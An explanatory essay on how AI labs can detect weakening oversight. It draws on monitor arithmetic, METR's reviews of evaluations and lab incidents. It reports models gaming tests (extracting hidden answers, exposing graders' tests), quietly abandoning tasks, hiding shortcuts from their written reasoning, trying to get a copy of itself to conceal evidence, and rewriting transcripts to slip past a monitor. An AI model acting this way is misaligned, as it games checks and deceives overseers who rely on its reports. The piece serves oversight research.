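# How AI labs can detect that their own oversight is weakening

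## What it means to monitor an oversight process

The labs that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), test each model before release and watch what it does afterwards. A lab's oversight process consists of these tests, the automated monitors, the people who read what the monitors flag, and the procedures for acting on their findings. Most of what a lab knows about the safety of its models comes from this process, but the process can become less effective while the models look as safe as before. Monitoring an oversight process means measuring how well it finds problems rather than how many it finds.

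Labs' own safety policies can fail to distinguish monitoring an AI system from monitoring the safeguards on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the policies that AI developers publish, gave one developer 50% on whether it would notice a safeguard slipping below its required level. The developer planned to log every action of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools) and search the logs automatically for evidence of harm. This would monitor the agents but not measure whether the safeguards work. The developer did propose tests of the safeguards, such as counting how many accounts a team of mock attackers could create without detection, but apparently only for a single report and not as a continuing check.

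### From evaluation to decision

The oversight process starts with evaluation before release, followed by automated monitoring, human review, and a decision by someone with the authority to stop or change something.

In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the first link is a suite of evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous capability. OpenAI sorts capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The company also weighs other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It treats a one-time capability test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

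*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the usual arrangement inside labs, in which a monitor model reads transcripts of agents' actions and flags suspicious ones, and people examine the flagged transcripts and choose a response. The monitoring is "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers that come before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation.

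According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), a second stage at Anthropic filters out false positives and passes only about 50 agent transcripts a week to researchers, who read them by hand.

The last step in an oversight process is the decision. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

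A lab can formally have all four links and still get little oversight from them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined output only makes an automated process look supervised. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, separate oversight capacity (the expertise, staff and tools a lab has for the job) from the oversight it actually achieves. Cost or negligence can make the second fall short of the first, so the number of reviewers or a list of monitoring tools is weak evidence that the lab is catching problems.

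### Five ways the chain weakens

None of the following requires anyone to decide that oversight should get worse.

- Tests go stale. A test loses its value when every new model scores near the top, or when its questions leak into the training data, as happened when OpenAI found that several standard benchmarks had got into the training set of GPT-4, a case that Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recounts.
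- Monitors drift. What a monitor catches can change because the model, the traffic, the rules or the monitor itself has changed; a monitor whose rules describe last year's tricks for getting round a model's safety training will probably catch fewer of this year's, even if nobody has touched it.
- Reviewers tire. Scrutiny declines in people who must approve a long run of mostly harmless actions (approval fatigue), and Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a pattern that would fit it in leading open-source AI projects, where the output of code rose and human review comments per line fell.
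- People defer to automation. They accept an automated judgement even when it is wrong (automation bias): in one Anthropic experiment, researchers followed healthy-looking automated scores for three days before someone opened the notebook that a group of Claude agents shared and found that the agents had quietly given up part of their task, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report.
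- Safety staff are open to capture, meaning that they come to serve the interests of those they review; a reviewer whose promotion depends on the goodwill of a product team might, for instance, start settling borderline cases in favour of release.

The evidence that reviewers are tiring is the most ambiguous of these. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code needed fewer, or that automated reviewers had taken over the easy ones. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote lab staff, including the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

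The five also make each other worse. If reviewers have stopped reading the underlying work and look only at what the monitor flags, nobody can notice that the monitor has drifted. Chan and colleagues describe a similar problem in automated research, where AI systems produce more code and experiments for people to check while those people lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors.

### The basic measures

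Coverage is the share of relevant activity that a monitor or reviewer examines. Roughly half of the text from Anthropic's agent systems passed through one of the company's monitors at some point, according to ai.rud.is. Coverage changes over time and sometimes increases. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

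The detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the share of real problems in the examined cases that the monitor or reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A more suspicious monitor usually flags more real problems but also more harmless cases, and each false alarm takes up a reviewer's time.

These quantities fix the number of flags. Suppose a lab's traffic contains N real problems and H harmless cases, and a monitor with coverage c, detection rate d and false alarm rate f examines it. If coverage is the same for both kinds of case, then on average:

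flags = c × (N × d + H × f)

missed problems = N × (1 − c × d)

A lab sees the flags and can usually work out c from its own systems. H is close to the total volume of traffic. The lab does not know N, d or f, and it cannot solve for all three with one equation.

Losses compound across the stages of an oversight process. In a hypothetical process, a monitor examines half of all activity and flags 90% of the problems it sees, a later filter keeps 80% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what reaches them. Out of 100 real problems, about 29 would reach someone who can act. GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks (the 90% in this example) but not how often those attacks survive the later filters and reach a person (the 29).

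Latency is the time between an event and when someone who can act on it finds out. Offline monitoring always has some latency, because the monitor starts reading only after the agent has finished. In Anthropic's notebook experiment, it was up to three days. That delay matters little if a research task is going slowly, but it would matter a great deal if an agent were copying data out of the company.

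Measures also differ in when they become available. A lagging indicator counts failures or harms that have already occurred. For example, Chan and colleagues suggest that labs go back over AI-generated work, find the defects, and compare how much oversight the defective pieces had received. The comparison is informative, but it includes only the defects that someone has found, so a process that misses defects will also undercount them. A leading indicator measures the state of a safeguard before any harm occurs. One example is the share of deliberate sabotage attempts that a lab's monitors catch in a controlled exercise.

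### How the flag count can stay level while misses rise

Suppose the monitor examines everything, so that coverage is 100%, and compare two quarters.

| | Real problems | Detection rate | Problems flagged | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 | 90% | 90 | 10 |
| Second quarter | 200 | 45% | 90 | 110 |

The dashboard shows 90 flags in both quarters. Missed problems have gone from 10 to 110.

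The example has problems double just as the detection rate halves to keep the arithmetic simple, but a rise in problems and a fall in detection can share a cause. A more capable model may do more work and so cause more problems, while the old monitor recognises those problems less often. Even if the rise only partly offset the fall, a serious decline in detection would look like ordinary variation in the number of problems caught.

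A rise in false alarms can also hide a decline in detection. If the first quarter also has 10,000 harmless cases and a false alarm rate of 1%, it produces 190 flags, of which 90 are real. If the number of real problems then stays at 100 while the detection rate falls to 45% and the false alarm rate rises to 1.45%, the total is again 190. Careful reviewers would have a clue in this case, because the share of flags that are real drops from 47% to 24%. They would have no such clue in the two quarters shown in the table, because the false alarm rate stays at 1% and the flags contain the same mix of real problems and false alarms each time.

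In an extreme case at Anthropic, filters on contractor chats were off for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* attributes the failure to a setting meant for internal testing, which turned off both the blocking of dangerous conversations and the flags that would have marked them for review. This stream therefore produced zero flags, the same number it would have produced if no contractor had asked about a weapon. Anthropic published a risk report in February 2026, during this period, that did not cover the contractor stream. When the company later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, staff read 62 that the scan had marked as high-risk and found no misuse in which the model had given actionable help. That finding is reassuring about the harm, but the flag count could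 not have shown it.

A rising flag count can also be misleading. When a lab starts monitoring activity it used to ignore, the number of flags tends to rise even if its models behave exactly as before. A manager who judged the safety team by that number would penalise it for improving its monitoring.

Examining the models' outputs does not solve this problem, because a model that hides its misbehaviour well produces much the same visible record as a model with nothing to hide. OpenAI's second risk tier for loss of control describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which is known as evaluation awareness. Issues in Science and Technology compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and changed the engine's performance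 until the test was over, so the engines would have looked clean to regulators who saw only the test results. The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas a model may learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

### Evidence that does not depend on the flags

To tell the two quarters apart, a lab needs a number that doesn't come from the monitor's flags. Four kinds of evidence can provide one.

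In a planted test, the lab inserts known problems into the normal flow of work, so it knows how many there were to catch. If a monitor flags 45% of the planted problems, and they resemble real ones, then 90 flagged real problems imply a total of about 200.

A second review of unflagged cases looks for problems the monitor missed in real traffic. In the example with 10,000 harmless cases, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would contain about one missed problem in the first quarter and about eleven in the second. But the second reviewer must be able to see what the monitor overlooked. Manheim and Homewood caution that auditing logs for past errors works only if the audit can identify what happened. An audit that uses the same model and instructions as the monitor may repeat its mistakes.

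Records of how the process is run include how long reviewers spend on a case and how often they overrule the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists such signals for a hospital that uses an AI tool, including alert rates, clusters of overrides by clinicians and the time staff take to process the tool's output. These signals are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because review times can fall when reviewers gain experience or when they pay less attention.

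Outside inspection brings in people who do not answer to the lab's management. For example, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. Inspectors can check how the lab carried out the other three methods, including who wrote the planted tests and which traffic the lab left out of the sample.

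## Tests that stopped being informative: Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol

Labs usually rule out a dangerous capability by testing simpler skills that it would require. For example, a model that cannot speed up a short piece of code cannot do the whole job of an AI researcher. But a model that passes the simpler test may or may not have the dangerous capability, so the lab needs other evidence. A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer separates safe from unsafe levels of capability.

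Anthropic reached that point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. A few months later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, when three ways of scoring the same test runs gave estimates that differed by more than a factor of 20.

### A staff survey in place of tests

Anthropic's safety policy required it to decide whether Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. If it could, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from the model pursuing the wrong goals and show that it had reduced them to an acceptable level. To settle the question, the company gave the model research tasks with pass marks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document that a lab publishes alongside a new model to describe its tests, includes these results:

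| Task | Pass mark | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190× at best with standard tools, 427× with experimental ones |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4× | 34× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 21 to 22 at best |
| Second suite of research tasks | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version | error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 (fail) |
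| Writing a compiler, complex tests | 90% | 66% (fail) |

Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speed-up on the first task. It concluded that most of its automated tests no longer helped rule out the capability, and that it would probably stop using them.

The model still failed one test that Anthropic used to check for a lower level of capability than the research tasks. On 45 of the harder problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, it solved 21 on average, slightly under the pass mark of 22.5. The tests apparently can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, which makes a pass on any one of them harder to interpret.

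The remaining evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tools and supporting software could, within three months, turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either used an easier or different threshold or judged the model less capable on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 of 16.

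Anthropic had not decided in advance what result would rule out the capability. It expected only that a model over the threshold would get many positive answers across most parts of the company. It is unclear whether five out of sixteen, the count before the follow-up, would have qualified as "many".

The company called this conclusion more tenuous than for any previous model and expected that models in the near future could cross the threshold. It also wrote the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so that the report did not depend on the survey.

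### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic relied on the survey again in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines that argument. Anthropic had shown METR the survey questions, which were not public.

The lowest available answer to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)." Sixteen people who each estimated a 45% chance would have given the same unanimous answer as sixteen who estimated 1%. METR rated this a significant issue, and it is probably the most damaging one, because no set of answers to that question could have supported the words "very low".

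METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". Staff read in its first lines that their answers would help decide whether the model fell under ASL-4, Anthropic's next safety level. The heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

The follow-up was also biased. Anthropic went back only to the five people whose answers implied higher risk and didn't ask the other eleven whether they had also misread the threshold, so the count could fall but not rise. METR added that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pushed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

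One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review. In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The correction barely changes the result, but readers of the system card could not have found the error because the card described all five cases as resolved.

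The sample was also small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees had all said no, up to about 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view (at 95% confidence). The sample was not random, and choosing it was difficult because heavy users of the model may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while people who rarely use it can't judge it well. Anthropic deliberately looked beyond the heavy users for this survey.

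Two of METR's objections would apply even to a much better survey. The first is that people may not be able to judge how much AI affects their work, which METR doubts because of its own randomised trials of AI coding tools. The Opus 4.6 survey gives some support to this doubt, since respondents' estimates of how much the model raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. The second is that ruling out full automation does not rule out danger, because progress could still accelerate dramatically if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction.

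METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a risky field of science. Anthropic had also shared unpublished evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not enough. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the published report.

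Anthropic released the model before the months of public use. The company was probably right about the risk, but it decided on weaker grounds than those that later persuaded METR.

METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, and a record of what access each respondent had to the model and for how long. Beyond surveys, it suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as spending on the inputs to AI research and the efficiency of training algorithms.

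### One model with three time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

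To estimate the horizon, METR runs a model several times on each of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The curve that METR (2026) sets out in a researcher's note on the method can be written as:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half.

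In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol this way and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same agent software. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another it packed code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. The estimate then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

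| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which show where a strong model begins to fail. The remaining data barely limit how far the fitted curve can extend to the right. Counting the attempts as successes has a stronger effect, because the curve is then fitted as if the model could do those tasks.

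None of the three rules is clearly correct. Marking a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, though it may have just found a quicker way. Marking it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. Leaving it out assumes that the tasks the model cheats on are much like the ones where it doesn't, but here many of the excluded tasks were the long ones.

METR did not consider any of the numbers robust. It instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. As with Opus 4.6, the conclusion may well be right, but the test designed to support it provided little evidence.

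METR was somewhat reassured by how visible the model's bad behaviour was. OpenAI had noticed and reported incidents in which the model broke rules or hid what it had done, so METR expected it to notice anything worse. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. In one of the reported incidents, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence.

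A drop in visible faults is good news as long as monitors still catch the same share of planted violations. Without planted tests, every result could seem alarming, because even a low fault count might mean that monitors are missing violations.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra, the company's next major model, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. The flag count alone therefore could not establish that Astra was better behaved, although OpenAI's other tests suggest that it is.

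### Signs that a test is going stale

A lab can usually see a test losing its value before the test fails outright. The easiest sign to spot is scores near the ceiling. In METR's formula, the information a task gives about a model's horizon is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of passing the task. A task the model passes 98% of the time gives about 8% as much information as one it passes half the time. By September 2026, according to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3.

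A test's practical ceiling can be well below 100%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of the test's questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a lab that required a perfect score before retiring MMLU would never retire it. Near-perfect scores on safety tests are also ambiguous. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.99% on OpenAI's tests of whether users can override higher-priority instructions, which could mean that the model is very hard to attack or that the attacks were too weak.

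A test can also run out of hard items while its average score still looks fine. In January 2026, METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but none took more than 30 hours (METR, 2026). By May, METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. With so few long tasks, a handful can greatly change the result. When a METR researcher left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of one small group of machine-learning tasks.

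Leaked answers would produce the same drop, because a model that had seen the public tasks in training would do worse once they were removed. METR asked Anthropic, which said it had not trained on them. METR thinks the scores were probably legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is generally unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. Comparing scores on public and private items is still an easy routine check, as long as labs treat a gap as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a leak. Anthropic had more doubt about the model's 99.79% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for high-school students, and suspected that leaked answers had inflated the score.

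It is harder to notice when results depend heavily on the scoring rules, because a lab normally applies only one set of rules. GPT-5.6 Sol is the most extreme example. With Opus 4.6, the METR researcher changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved its record, but surprisingly, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was shallow partly because the model had failed a few easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

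The software around the model can affect a test result as much as the scoring method does. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic changed the agent software. A lab could score each important test under two or three defensible set-ups and record the spread. If the spread is wider than the gap between the model's score and the danger threshold, the lab cannot tell from the test whether the model has crossed the threshold.

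Rising evaluation awareness affects tests of behaviour more than tests of skill. OpenAI looked back at a part of o3's training that came before any safety training and measured how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, even though this part of training included none, and stayed at zero on capability tests. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, rose on both kinds of test.

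A later fall in that rate may not mean the model has improved. In one scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming dropped from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between that stage and the released model, while falsification and other misaligned actions dropped from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down. METR worried about the same ambiguity in GPT-5.6 Sol's successors. Anthropic (2026) found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always put into words. Counting suspicious remarks therefore gives only a minimum for how often a model is aware of being evaluated, and labs also need methods that look for awareness inside the model.

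### Why a harder test is not enough

The usual response to a test that has stopped being informative is to build a harder one. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in Issues in Science and Technology that this is necessary but doesn't address the cause. They describe a "measurement trap", in which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, as when schools teach to the test. They argue that this happens faster in AI because developers compete on public scores, and a model in training can adapt to whatever earns a high score without any person having to understand the test or plan how to game it. A replacement test is subject to the same pressures, so it becomes less informative too.

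They also want oversight bodies to learn from the decay, following the management theorist Chris Argyris's idea of double-loop learning. Replacing a saturated benchmark is single-loop learning, which becomes double-loop when the oversight body also asks why anyone thought the old benchmark was adequate and whether the same assumption underlies the other tests.

In practice, this would mean regularly reviewing whether each test still tracks the intended risk. Gasser and colleagues would have reviewers watch for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the top models, leaked test items, and benchmark gains that do not appear in real use. Tests would lapse unless someone revalidated them. Several evaluators with different incentives would do this work to reduce the risk of capture.

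They use the Hubble Space Telescope as an example of what happens without an independent check. Before launch, instruments indicated that its main mirror had the right shape, but they were out of calibration, and the mirror was off by about two microns. Repeating the test with the same instruments would have given the same wrong result.

METR's task suite supports the claim that replacing a test helps only for a while. The warning about horizons above 16 hours came just over three months after the release of the suite with more long tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also provides evidence of the gap between benchmarks and real use. Hong tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

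The argument is weaker where it assumes that tests stop being informative only because models adapt to them. Opus 4.6 seems to have outgrown Anthropic's research tasks mostly because it got better at research. When that happens, a harder test makes the results informative again for a while. A harder test helps much less if the model recognizes that it is being tested or cheats, because either behavior can carry over to the new test. A lab that retires a test should therefore record why it stopped being informative, since different causes need different fixes.

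Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results, which fits the Hubble comparison uncomfortably well. The company saw no significant danger in this because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. But it warned that teams in a hurry may accept changes to their evaluations that they don't fully understand.

### What evaluators do now

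Later system cards rely less on fixed pass marks. In June 2026, Anthropic gave two reasons for concluding that Claude Mythos 5 was not close to automating AI research. The model had concrete shortcomings compared with Anthropic's own researchers, and Anthropic's index of model capabilities showed no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. Anthropic also cited testing by METR that supported this conclusion.

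A list of specific failures is easier for an outsider to check than a poll, and a trend line is closer to what METR had asked for. But staff still decide which shortcomings matter, and an index built from benchmarks can't measure further improvement once models reach the top scores, unless someone keeps adding harder benchmarks. A trend can also change quickly. In November METR published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

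Anthropic assesses models behind the frontier by comparing them with models it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged very low. This saves a good deal of testing, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

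On a test of running online influence campaigns, Mythos 5.1 without its usual training to refuse harmful requests scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That is more honest than forcing a pass or fail, but a policy needs to say what a lab must do while the question remains open.

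OpenAI retired two sets of tests for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) because recent models had saturated them. For harmful requests, it now uses tests drawn from real conversations and built around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that scores from older system cards are generally not comparable with the new scores.

A new model can look much better than older ones on a test built from the older models' failures, simply because nobody designed the test's attacks for it. OpenAI notes that its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) was meant to defeat earlier models, so those models' low scores on it are expected. To partly correct for this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an automated attacker that it had kept out of the new model's training.

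METR has changed its methods too. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented its latest capability results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in its original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Human judging again leaves some room for models to score higher, but judges are slow and may disagree. The older tasks were appealing partly because they could be scored automatically.

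Ten days later, METR published a pilot study that doesn't use pass marks, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster. Participants using Fable 5 matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

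This kind of measurement uses observed work instead of the guesses about productivity in Anthropic's survey, and it can still distinguish between models when both can do the task. But it covers only one task so far, and each comparison takes skilled people many hours. It also measures how much a model helps a person, and that help could stay modest even as the model became able to do the job alone.

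## Written reasoning exposed to graders by mistake at three labs

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and labs read this text for signs that a model is cheating or hiding something. For example, OpenAI used o3's written reasoning to count how often the model mentioned being tested. The text is informative only while a model has no incentive to keep things out of it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that they had accidentally let the graders that score a model's work in training take its reasoning into account. Grading a model this way can create that incentive.

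### What the reasoning tells a lab

*CoT Monitoring* (2025), an OpenAI paper, tested how much it helps a monitor to read an agent's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning. GPT-4o, an older model, checked for cheating on coding tasks by an agent that was then OpenAI's most advanced model. It detected cheating much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it had only the agent's actions and outputs. Labs often have to oversee a strong model with a weaker one, and the reasoning makes this easier. A weak monitor may not be able to work out why a change to a file is a cheat, but it can recognize a stated plan to pass the test without fixing the bug.

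Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview, expresses little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning is a complete and accurate account of how it reaches its answers. Anthropic claims only that if a topic doesn't appear in the text, the model is probably not using the text to work through it. Any thinking about that topic would then have to happen inside the network in the time it takes to produce one fragment of a word, which limits how complicated it can be. To check whether Mythos Preview might be using its reasoning as a kind of code, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, and the model did just as well.

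A model may write down its thoughts because a hard task requires it, or out of habit on an easier one, and a lab can learn from the written reasoning in both cases. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, thinks that grading the reasoning mostly weakens the habit. In its view, the model doesn't get better at thinking silently, but it stops writing down thoughts that it didn't need to write down. Those thoughts could be a lab's best evidence of a model's motives.

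### How grading teaches a model to leave things out

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, or episode. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it can't fix a bug and will copy the expected answers into the code instead, and then does so. A grader that sees only the code may give it full marks, but one that also sees the reasoning will probably mark it down. The model can recover the lost marks by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and a grader that can't detect the cheat from the code alone will reward both equally.

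*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) had warned that written reasoning might be a fragile source of evidence and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *CoT Monitoring* had already found that strong training pressure on the reasoning taught models to hide their intent.

One of Anthropic's stress tests suggests how much repeated feedback helps a model avoid detection. Anthropic took transcripts in which its training monitor reliably caught cheating and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that the monitor would be less likely to notice. With a single attempt, the model lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still caught every cheat often enough to rate it a severe issue. With up to 50 edits and a view of the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the cheats below that level. Anthropic considers the second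 set-up unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against this monitor. But a grader that reads a model's reasoning also gives the model repeated feedback, over far more than 50 attempts.

Google's accident provides the clearest measurement of the effects. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A lab that counted only admitted shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. To measure the unmentioned share, Google needed some way to identify shortcuts that the model had not admitted. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

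### Anthropic: three models and an earlier warning

Anthropic also has a rule against training on written reasoning. It keeps its monitors and alignment audits out of training so they can serve as an independent test of the trained model. When a monitor or audit reveals a problem, staff build a separate, simpler evaluation that reproduces it and use that evaluation to develop the fix.

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error had given the code that calculates the reward access to the model's reasoning. In some cases, preference models, which are trained to judge which of several responses is better, also had access. The error occurred in three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems.

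The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lasted through the training of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and the public still did not know about it two months after the release. The passage that discloses the error gives its size and location but not when it began, how Anthropic found it or what the company repaired. Anthropic redacted part of the passage to protect its intellectual property.

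Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to think or keep secrets without leaving a trace in the text. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task while a monitor watches, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. A second test of the same skill showed no clear change from Opus 4.6. Neither result is strong evidence about the error's effect, because Mythos Preview is far more capable than Opus 4.6 and both models had the same fault in their training.

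Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. With Claude Opus 4, graders saw the reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this. With Opus 4.6, a separate technical error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported this error in the model's system card, but a much larger error of the same kind also affected the model, so readers of the card would have greatly underestimated the exposure.

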